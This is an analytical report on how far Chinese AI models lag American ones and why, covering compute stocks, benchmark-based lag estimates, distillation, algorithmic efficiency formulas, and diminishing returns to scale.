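A government can keep investing when private companies cannot, and can pay for data centres that make no profit. Public money could replace some of the revenue that China's AI companies lack, but it does not supply customers. AI Frontiers described idle chips in badly run state-owned centres, which suggests that subsidies can buy hardware that does little useful work. Subsidies also cannot buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell to China, though they can help pay for domestic ones. Denial already pushes private money towards domestic chips too. Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects to get most of its new AI compute from its own chip division after 2027. McGuire worries that if the United States loosened its controls, China might have enough chips to offer cheap, subsidised data centres to developing countries.

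Electricity is a more solid Chinese advantage. Goldman Sachs has estimated that China could have about 400 gigawatts of spare power capacity by 2030, more than ten times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the start of 2026. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus, about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, that spare capacity could run roughly 190 million H100e. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025.

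China has too few chips to use up its available electricity, so more electricity would add little to its compute for now. Plentiful power mainly lets it use chips that do less work per watt. This advantage would become much more valuable if Chinese companies could get far more chips, or if American companies had chips but not enough power to run them.

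## How far behind are models built with less compute?

In the first half of 2026, the best Chinese models were about five to eight months behind the best American ones. China's stock of AI compute was about two years behind, so the shortage of chips has held its models back much less than you would expect from the gap in hardware. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough chips can run them. The best American models are closed, so the gap between the two countries is almost the same as the gap between open and closed models.

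### How testers measure the lag

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, on one scale. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model released so far and calculates how long ago the best American model at the time scored no higher. Up to December 2025, this lag averaged seven months. It ranged from four to 14 months, reaching 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

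Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. The four-month estimate is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if chance could plausibly explain its lower score. If the open model must score higher, the gap is six months.

The measured lag depends on how it is defined, because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely get identical scores. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists three options: count from the American model that scored just below the Chinese one, count from the one that scored just above, or compare smooth trend lines. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Counting from GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) gives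 a lag of eight months, and counting from Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025) gives five. Epoch AI's trend line shows the frontier rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 7.8 points more, which at that rate is between six and seven months of progress.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests. It treats models as students sitting an exam, using a simple form of what psychologists call item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

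p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher, on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI calculates these scores by finding the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same approach to a newer Chinese model.

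METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures the length of task a model can manage. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first times skilled people on the tasks, which are mostly in software, and then fits a curve of each model's success rate against the time the people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In 2025, METR published results for Chinese models in *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* and in a later evaluation of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models.

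| Chinese model | Date | Comparable American models | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | September 2024 | about 4 months | METR |
| DeepSeek's mid-2025 models | mid-2025 | late 2024 | about half a year | METR |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | about March 2025 | about 8 months | METR |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | August 2025 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | August to November 2025 | 5 to 8 months | Epoch AI |
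| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | December 2025 | about 6 months | CAISI |

METR measured a time horizon of 58 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking, close to the hour or so that the best American models had reached by March 2025. METR ran the model through an outside hosting company, which may have lowered its score.

By these figures, the lag grew during 2025 and shrank a little in early 2026, but the testers use different methods, and one strong release can move the result by months. The table also understates the usual lag, because the lag is shortest on the day a new Chinese model comes out and then grows until the next one. Tests of single models leave out this growth, which Epoch AI's daily averages include.

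Evidence for the second half of 2026 is thinner and mixed. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that the gap could reach nine months. That month, the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which also combines benchmarks into an index, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. All three are American, but a ranking alone doesn't measure the lag in months.

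### Why a gap of 3% can be a gap of six months

The gap looks smallest when expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10–15% over the previous year. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores rise, and scores barely rise once models can answer nearly every question. In CAISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 got 98.6% on a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 got 100%, so the problems were too easy to measure a lead.

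Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier rather than eight, and tuning may explain the difference. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark. On PortBench, a software benchmark that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Some of that wider gap may come from the type of task, since PortBench involves rewriting whole programs in another language. But Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

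CAISI may have its own bias. It is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls, and when its first DeepSeek evaluation came out in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI did commit to its benchmarks before it saw the results for V4 Pro, which limited its ability to pick ones that favored American models. But its weighting still affects how far behind Chinese models appear, because cybersecurity, where they have done badly, counts for a fifth of the total.

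Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, had some of the most uneven results. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) then judged that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought the gap could narrow to weeks. A few days later, British and American government testers published cybersecurity results. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the top American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

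The longer and harder the task, the further Kimi K3 fell behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that would take a human expert 32 steps and about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In the attack-writing test, the American models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

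Much of the value of AI agents lies in long tasks, and a fixed lag in months can hide a growing difference in the length of tasks models can manage, as it can with compute. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model eight months ahead can manage tasks between four and five times as long. Time horizons are difficult to measure at the frontier. METR considered its older set of tasks unreliable above 16 hours, and METR (2026) notes that all the tasks in one of its main sets are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people.

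Public comparisons also leave out models that American companies have not released. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026, when only selected users had access to it. Companies test models internally before releasing them, so the American lead is probably longer inside the laboratories than in public comparisons. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but they seem to have less reason to hold them back. The comparisons can also overstate the American lead for customers. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the public versions can do less in cybersecurity than the versions it tested.

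### How much do Chinese developers copy?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer can send millions of questions to an American model, collect the answers and reasoning, and train its own model to produce similar ones. The developer then doesn't have to repeat all of the American company's search for what works.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but the accusation is specific. If it is right, distillation took place on a large scale, but the number of exchanges does not show how much it improved the Chinese models.

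The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain that model's weakness in cyberattacks. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for help with attacks, which leaves few good answers to copy. But CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall, and if distillation were the explanation, the cybersecurity gap should be the larger one. Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, may simply have put less work into cybersecurity.

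A follower can stay close behind by distilling the leader's models, but it has to wait for each new model, and the leader can make distillation harder. Ahmed gives a crackdown on distillation as one reason Chinese models may fall further behind. If American companies stop distillation and the lag hardly changes, distillation was never very important to keeping it short.

### What the lag says about compute

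Chinese developers have come this close with surprisingly little compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the index after a training run that Epoch AI estimates at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4, which xAI released six months earlier, scored 147.4 with about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 scored 150.0 with about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI marks both American compute estimates as speculative, and a later model can use better methods, so these ratios are weak evidence of how much difference compute made at any one time.

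An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would do about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have trained Kimi K2.5 in 100 days on about 1,700 H100s. Even if its experiments took ten times as much compute as the training run, fewer than 20,000 H100s would have been enough for both, and Chinese companies have the equivalent of about 2.8 million. China's compute shortage did not rule out a training run of this size, but it could still have limited how many ideas Moonshot tried, how large a model it could build and how many customers it could serve.

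Skill also matters. By the end of 2025 Meta owned more AI compute than all Chinese companies combined, yet its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 132.7 on Epoch AI's index, below the 136.5 that DeepSeek's V3 had reached a month earlier. The French company Mistral could buy any chip it could afford, but its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9, below DeepSeek-R1 from that January. CAISI noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were producing models near the frontier, so China's position no longer depends on one exceptional team.

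Meta's later history is better evidence that compute matters. After an expensive hiring campaign, Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. It scored 155.1 on the index, 3.5 points more than Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese model on the index that month. Meta, which had plenty of chips, had gone from behind the Chinese developers to ahead of them in a year. No Chinese company has yet passed the American frontier in the same way, although China has several strong teams. This one case cannot separate the effect of Meta's chips from that of its new staff, but it suggests that skilled researchers get further when they have more compute.

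Leaks in the controls are also part of why the lag is short. According to ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled and rented chips make up about half of the compute available to Chinese companies. Without those chips, the compute gap, measured as a ratio, would have been about twice as large. It is unclear whether the lag would also have been much longer, because the training runs behind the leading Chinese models up to early 2026 were small enough to fit on legally owned chips.

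Denying compute may also take effect late, as Harithas expects, once the frontier requires much larger training runs. If denial were already the main influence, the lag should have kept growing as American companies built larger data centres. It grew in 2025, but GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier than V4 Pro had been two months earlier. Kimi K3 is also very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, so a lack of compute had not yet stopped Moonshot from building larger models.

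The November 2026 rule on rented compute should help separate these explanations, although the crackdown on distillation complicates the comparison. Losing rented chips should mainly delay companies that train abroad, such as Tencent, while losing access to the outputs of American models should hurt the companies that copied most, wherever their chips are. Models already in training when the rule arrived will keep coming out for months, so a steady lag in early 2027 would be weak evidence that the rule had failed.

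## Does algorithmic efficiency close the gap or preserve it?

China is about two years behind the United States in AI compute, but its best models are less than a year behind. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. This lets a follower build today what only the leader had enough computing power to build a year or two ago. But the leader can use the new methods too, and it has more chips to use them on.

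Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes algorithmic efficiency with a curve that plots capability against training compute. A better method shifts the whole curve, so a developer can reach any given capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. A developer's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by these efficiency gains.

### Cheaper for the follower, better for the leader

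*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is the fall in the cost of training a model to a given level of performance, and the performance effect is the rise in what a given budget can achieve. The paper adapts this idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which considers what would happen if models could learn from less data.

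Pilz and colleagues count both cheaper chips and better algorithms, which together can greatly reduce the cost of training. Training a model to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Their main example has three actors: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first nobody can train a model with a new "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the other two can build much better models.

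Suppose Capability X initially needs 1,000 units of compute, and the large investor can afford 500 units, the company 50 and the individual 1. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the large investor reaches X after about five months, the company after 20 months and the individual after almost four years. By the time the individual reaches X, the large investor can train a model that would have needed 500,000 units at the start, and still has 500 times the individual's effective compute.

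The performance effect may also be worth more to the leader. Tucker and colleagues note that a 5% rise in user engagement earns more for a company that already has more users. Pilz and colleagues add that the first developer to reach a useful new capability may have the market to itself until others catch up. The leader's advantage shrinks if performance approaches a ceiling where extra compute adds little.

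The three-actor example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each new method, and that people can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. The assumption that everyone gets each new method matters most here, because the leader could extend its lead if it kept the best methods to itself or gained more from them.

### From a ratio to a lag

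The same reasoning converts a ratio gap into a lag. Suppose the leader has *R* times the follower's effective compute, and the follower's effective compute grows *g*-fold a year. After *T* years the follower has *g*ᵀ times what it started with. It reaches the leader's starting level when *g*ᵀ = *R*, so

*T* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The growth factor *g* is the yearly growth in the follower's chips multiplied by the yearly gain in efficiency.

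The United States has about seven times China's compute, so *R* is 7. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If China's stock of chips stayed the same, *g* would be 6 and the lag about 13 months. If the stock also tripled every year, *g* would be 18 and the lag about 8 months. If the stock tripled every year but efficiency didn't improve, *g* would be 3 and the lag about 21 months, which is close to China's actual lag in compute.

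These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of China's real position. The calculation assumes that each country's chips form a single pool, that capability depends only on effective compute, and that both countries get every new method at the same moment. Eight months is also the longest lag in the range that testers measured for Chinese models in early 2026. The match could be luck, since the formula leaves out distillation, which also shortens the real lag.

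As with chip stocks, the lag stays the same as long as the ratio and the growth rate do. Efficiency gains that both countries share raise the growth rate, so they shorten the lag without changing who is ahead or by what ratio.

As the ratio of the leader's chips to the follower's rises, the follower's lag grows, but slowly. Leading companies' compute budgets can grow at quite different rates. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at threefold. If the leader's chips grew fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, the ratio would rise from 7 to about 17 in three years, and the lag from 8 months to about 12. Using a similar model of effective compute, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the performance gap can vanish or persist as the compute gap widens, depending on whether the performance measure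 has an upper limit.

### How fast efficiency improves

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency ranging from threefold to 60-fold. After two years, a given capability would need a ninth of the original compute at the low end and 1/3,600 at the high end. The lags vary much less, because they depend on the logarithm of the yearly gain.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag at a ratio gap of 7, chips constant | Lag at a ratio gap of 7, chips tripling yearly |
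|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 21 months | 11 months |
| 6-fold | 13 months | 8 months |
| 16-fold | 8 months | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 6 months | 4.5 months |

The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. It covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The highest estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. This estimate covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of capability, MIRI tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell.

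A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that some of the models in the comparison, such as xAI's Grok 3, probably used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes later models look very efficient by comparison. The commenter suggested estimating catch-up to wasteful models and to efficient ones separately. MIRI's figure also includes whatever later developers gained by copying earlier models. If followers alone improved this fast, the lag should have shrunk steadily, but for Chinese models it grew during 2025.

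*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) supports a figure near the low end. It separates the effects of training compute, release date and developer on the scores of 809 language models in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times more efficient between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5 times more efficient each year.

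Progress may have sped up since then. OpenAI has published data on how well its models predict text from its own codebase after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also reduce this error, so efficiency has not necessarily improved seven times faster.

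### Anthropic's account of its own progress

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI by publishing the same kind of data for Claude. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, noted that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

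About 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available to Chinese companies. If some frontier models needed no more than this, a lack of compute for the final training run can't be what stops Chinese companies from matching them. But Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

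Much of the recent progress seems to come from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and rewards a model for doing tasks well. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5, which was better at predicting text, scored only 137. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that open-weight reasoning models still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models when text prediction stays equally good.

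Mertens and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Kaplan. In their data, higher training compute accounts for 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. They infer that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

The disagreement is partly about dates, since their data end in March 2025, before most of the progress Kaplan describes. Their sample may also exaggerate the role of compute. Its best early model is Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was much weaker than GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was already out. Starting from such a small model makes the nearly 5,000-fold growth in frontier compute larger than the real growth. Kaplan's account covers only one company and comes from an executive arguing that training compute is a poor measure of what models can do.

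Mertens and colleagues find a strong access effect further from the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years. A country with little compute can therefore soon train a model as capable as an older one, even if frontier models remain out of reach.

### Methods that work better with more compute

The lag formula assumes that a new method multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that the most important methods help large developers more than small ones. Its authors tried to identify the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated for 2012 to 2023.

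Researchers removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Together, these innovations had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Other innovations, which the researchers took from published research, added a further gain of less than tenfold, so small developers' compute efficiency had improved less than 100-fold in total.

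Most of the missing gain seems to come from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and only 1/29 to reach a harder one, so its advantage grows with the size of the training run. The Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. But their models had at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for large training runs are extrapolations.

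*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also finds modest gains at small scale. Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs and training settings made it 3.7 times more efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. A small developer relying on public material therefore seems to have gained much less than the headline rates suggest.

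When an algorithm helps larger training runs more, how much it lengthens a follower's lag depends on how much less compute the follower has. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If the benefit grows smoothly between those sizes and the leader trains at the larger one, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would get a 3.2-fold gain, which would add less than a month to an eight-month lag. A follower with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute would get only a 1.4-fold gain.

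Several methods of this kind would compound the difference, but they should separate the poorest countries from both the United States and China much more than they separate China from the United States.

### What the leader keeps secret

A follower has to learn about a method before it can use it. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that leading companies increasingly keep their advances private, and that others get them through leaks, by hiring people who know them, or by discovering them independently.

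Most AI laboratories don't reveal how much compute they use for training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). It reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expected the company's disclosure to hurt it competitively. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's data would show competitors where the company stood. Both companies revealed how well their training was going, but such figures do little to help a rival copy the methods.

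Mertens and colleagues tried to measure the value of each company's private methods. After adjusting for compute and release date, they found that Microsoft's models were about 60 times more efficient than those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times more efficient. These figures measure the value of private methods only roughly, because they also include gains from distillation and good engineering. Efficiency also varied about 41-fold between models from the same company, so no company's methods gave it a reliable, fixed advantage.

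The lag formula can include secrecy. If the follower learns every method *d* years late, and efficiency improves *a*-fold a year, the lag becomes

*T* = (ln(*R*) + *d* × ln(*a*)) / ln(*g*)

If the leader has seven times the follower's compute, algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, and both sides' compute triples each year, the follower lags by about 8 months. Keeping every new method secret for six months lengthens that lag to about 12 months. Secrecy adds about four months rather than six because the follower's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

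Chinese models were only five to eight months behind in early 2026, so secret methods probably don't give the leaders a year's advantage. Either the important methods spread quickly or distillation gave Chinese developers some of the benefits without the methods. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than other developers, though Anthropic cannot see their data. If so, even other American companies lack some of the leader's efficiency.

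### How much compute a new idea needs

A follower can also invent its own methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much compute the researchers used. About half needed no more computation than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight older chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

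A quarter of the innovations required almost no computation, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. For example, researchers developed ZeRO, which spreads training over many chips, on hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, whose existing chips are probably enough.

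Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model. The omitted compute could be large, since final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The list also omits innovations from companies that don't publish their methods, and everything after pretraining, which has produced much of the recent progress. But researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner.

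Among algorithmic innovations that needed more than negligible compute to develop, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If current trends continue, a typical innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s in 2028. That is about 0.04% of the compute Chinese companies have today, but more than many smaller countries can get.

Small experiments can mislead, too. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues recount that later researchers found the rule was wrong, partly because it came from experiments on small models. By contrast, the Transformer's inventors needed little compute to find it, and it became more valuable as others trained larger models.

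China therefore has enough compute to invent new methods and to test the promising ones on fairly large models. With seven times as much compute for experiments, the United States can run about seven times as many tests of the same size. It probably won't find seven times as many useful methods, because researchers try their best ideas first and good researchers are scarce. The shortage of researchers would matter less if AI systems could do the research.

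## Do diminishing returns make a lead matter less?

Each tenfold increase in training compute improves a language model by less than the one before. A country with seven times its rival's compute might therefore end up with models that are barely better. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) formalizes this idea by comparing a "meek" model, whose developer has a small, fixed budget, with the best model of the day, whose developer spends more every year.

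### A gap that widens and then narrows

The argument starts from how well models predict text. A language model reads and writes in tokens, each about three quarters of a word, and its loss is its average error in predicting the next token. Loss falls with training compute *C*, measured in operations, roughly as

*L* = 1.7 + 1070 / *C*^0.155

The 1.7 is the lowest possible error, because nobody could predict human writing perfectly. The rest is avoidable, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of it. With 10²⁰ operations, which cost $1,000 in this model, the avoidable error is 0.85. Ten times as much compute reduces it by 0.26, and the next tenfold increase by only 0.18.

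Three growth rates then drive the comparison. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, better algorithms make that computing go 2.8 times as far, and the leader spends 3.6 times as much money. The meek developer benefits from better hardware and algorithms but never spends more, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader's grows 14-fold. If both start with compute *C*₀, the gap in loss after *t* years is

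gap = *A* / (*a*^*t* × *C*₀)^α − *A* / (*b*^*t* × *C*₀)^α

where *A* is 1070, α is 0.155, *a* is 3.9 and *b* is 14. The gap is zero at first, and it returns towards zero as both models approach the floor. It is largest at

*t* = ln(ln *b* / ln *a*) / (α × ln(*b* / *a*))

which comes to about 3.3 years. The starting budget cancels out of this formula, so it matters only for the date from which to count, the time when that budget could still pay for the best model in the world. An older scaling law has an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, and with it the peak comes much later. The paper says about ten years, though its formula gives nine.

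| Years | Leader's compute as a multiple of the meek developer's | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 |

After ten years the leader has 340,000 times as much compute, yet its advantage in loss is smaller than it was after one year. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which model predicts better. Their formula gives about 13 tokens when the advantage in loss is at its peak and about 220 after 20 years.

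The last row of the table could never happen, because a developer that started with $1,000 would by then be spending over $100 trillion on one model, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. But the gap would shrink without such extreme spending, even if the leader's budget stopped growing after five years.

A bigger problem for this report is that the meek developer can always buy the latest chips, which compute denial prevents. If a follower gets every new algorithm but no better chips, its effective compute grows 2.8-fold a year. The gap then peaks about five months later than it would with the latest chips and is about 40% larger, but it still closes.

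China's stock of chips is growing too, so suppose instead that the United States keeps seven times as much effective compute as China. American models would always have 26% less avoidable error than Chinese ones. If effective compute in both countries grew 18-fold a year, China would stay about eight months behind. But avoidable error would shrink by 36% a year in both countries, and so would the gap between them, so the eight-month lag would make less and less difference to how well Chinese models predicted text.

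### Measures with and without a ceiling

Few people care about text prediction for its own sake. In July 2026, Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes all three people who wrote the original paper, worked out exactly when the gap closes on other measures.

If a measure has an upper limit, the gap always closes eventually, because both models approach the same limit. If it has no limit, and its growth eventually settles into a steady pattern, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. After *t* years, the logarithm of compute is *t* × ln *b* + ln *C*₀ for the leader and *t* × ln *a* + ln *C*₀ for the follower. The difference keeps growing, so a measure that grows like log *C* leaves a gap that widens forever. Taking logarithms again gives a difference that settles at ln(ln *b* / ln *a*), or 0.66 with the numbers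 above, so the gap in a measure that grows like log log *C* settles at a constant size.

Very little grows more slowly than log log *C*, which rises by only 0.7 when *C* goes from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations. In practice, then, the gap closes on measures with a ceiling and stays open on most others.

The same ability can often be measured both on a scale with a maximum and on one without. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so the best possible score is 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can manage, and task length has no upper limit. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the leader's model makes half as many mistakes per step as the follower's.

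| Mistakes per step (follower, leader) | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.5% | 90.4%, 95.1% | 69 steps, 138 steps |
| 0.1%, 0.05% | 99.0%, 99.5% | 693 steps, 1,386 steps |

As both models improve, the leader's advantage on the ten-step task falls from nearly five percentage points to half a point, but its advantage in task length rises from 69 steps to 693. The engineer with the ten-step task would soon stop paying extra for the better model, while the engineer who needs to run longer tasks would keep paying for it.

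Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with an older trend in METR's time horizons. In their example, a developer's budget stops growing when GPT-4 comes out. With their settings, the leader's advantage on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years and drops below three points after ten. By then the leader's model can handle tasks about 200 times as long.

These calculations probably understate the gap on long tasks. If mistakes fell as the scaling law for text predicts, halving them would take about 90 times as much compute, and time horizons would grow only about 1.6-fold a year even if effective compute grew 18-fold a year. METR's latest figures imply that time horizons are growing tenfold a year. Much of the difference is probably due to reinforcement learning, which the scaling law leaves out. Gundlach and colleagues warned that their model might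 not hold for AI trained this way.

In games, how much extra strength helps also depends on the opponent. If two players have strengths *x* and *y*, the first wins a share *x* / (*x* + *y*) of their games. Against an opponent of strength 1, a player of strength 99 wins 99% of the time and one of strength 999 wins 99.9%, so the extra strength adds almost nothing. A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, and a supercomputer could hardly do better against the same person. But the player of strength 999 wins 91% of games against the player of strength 99.

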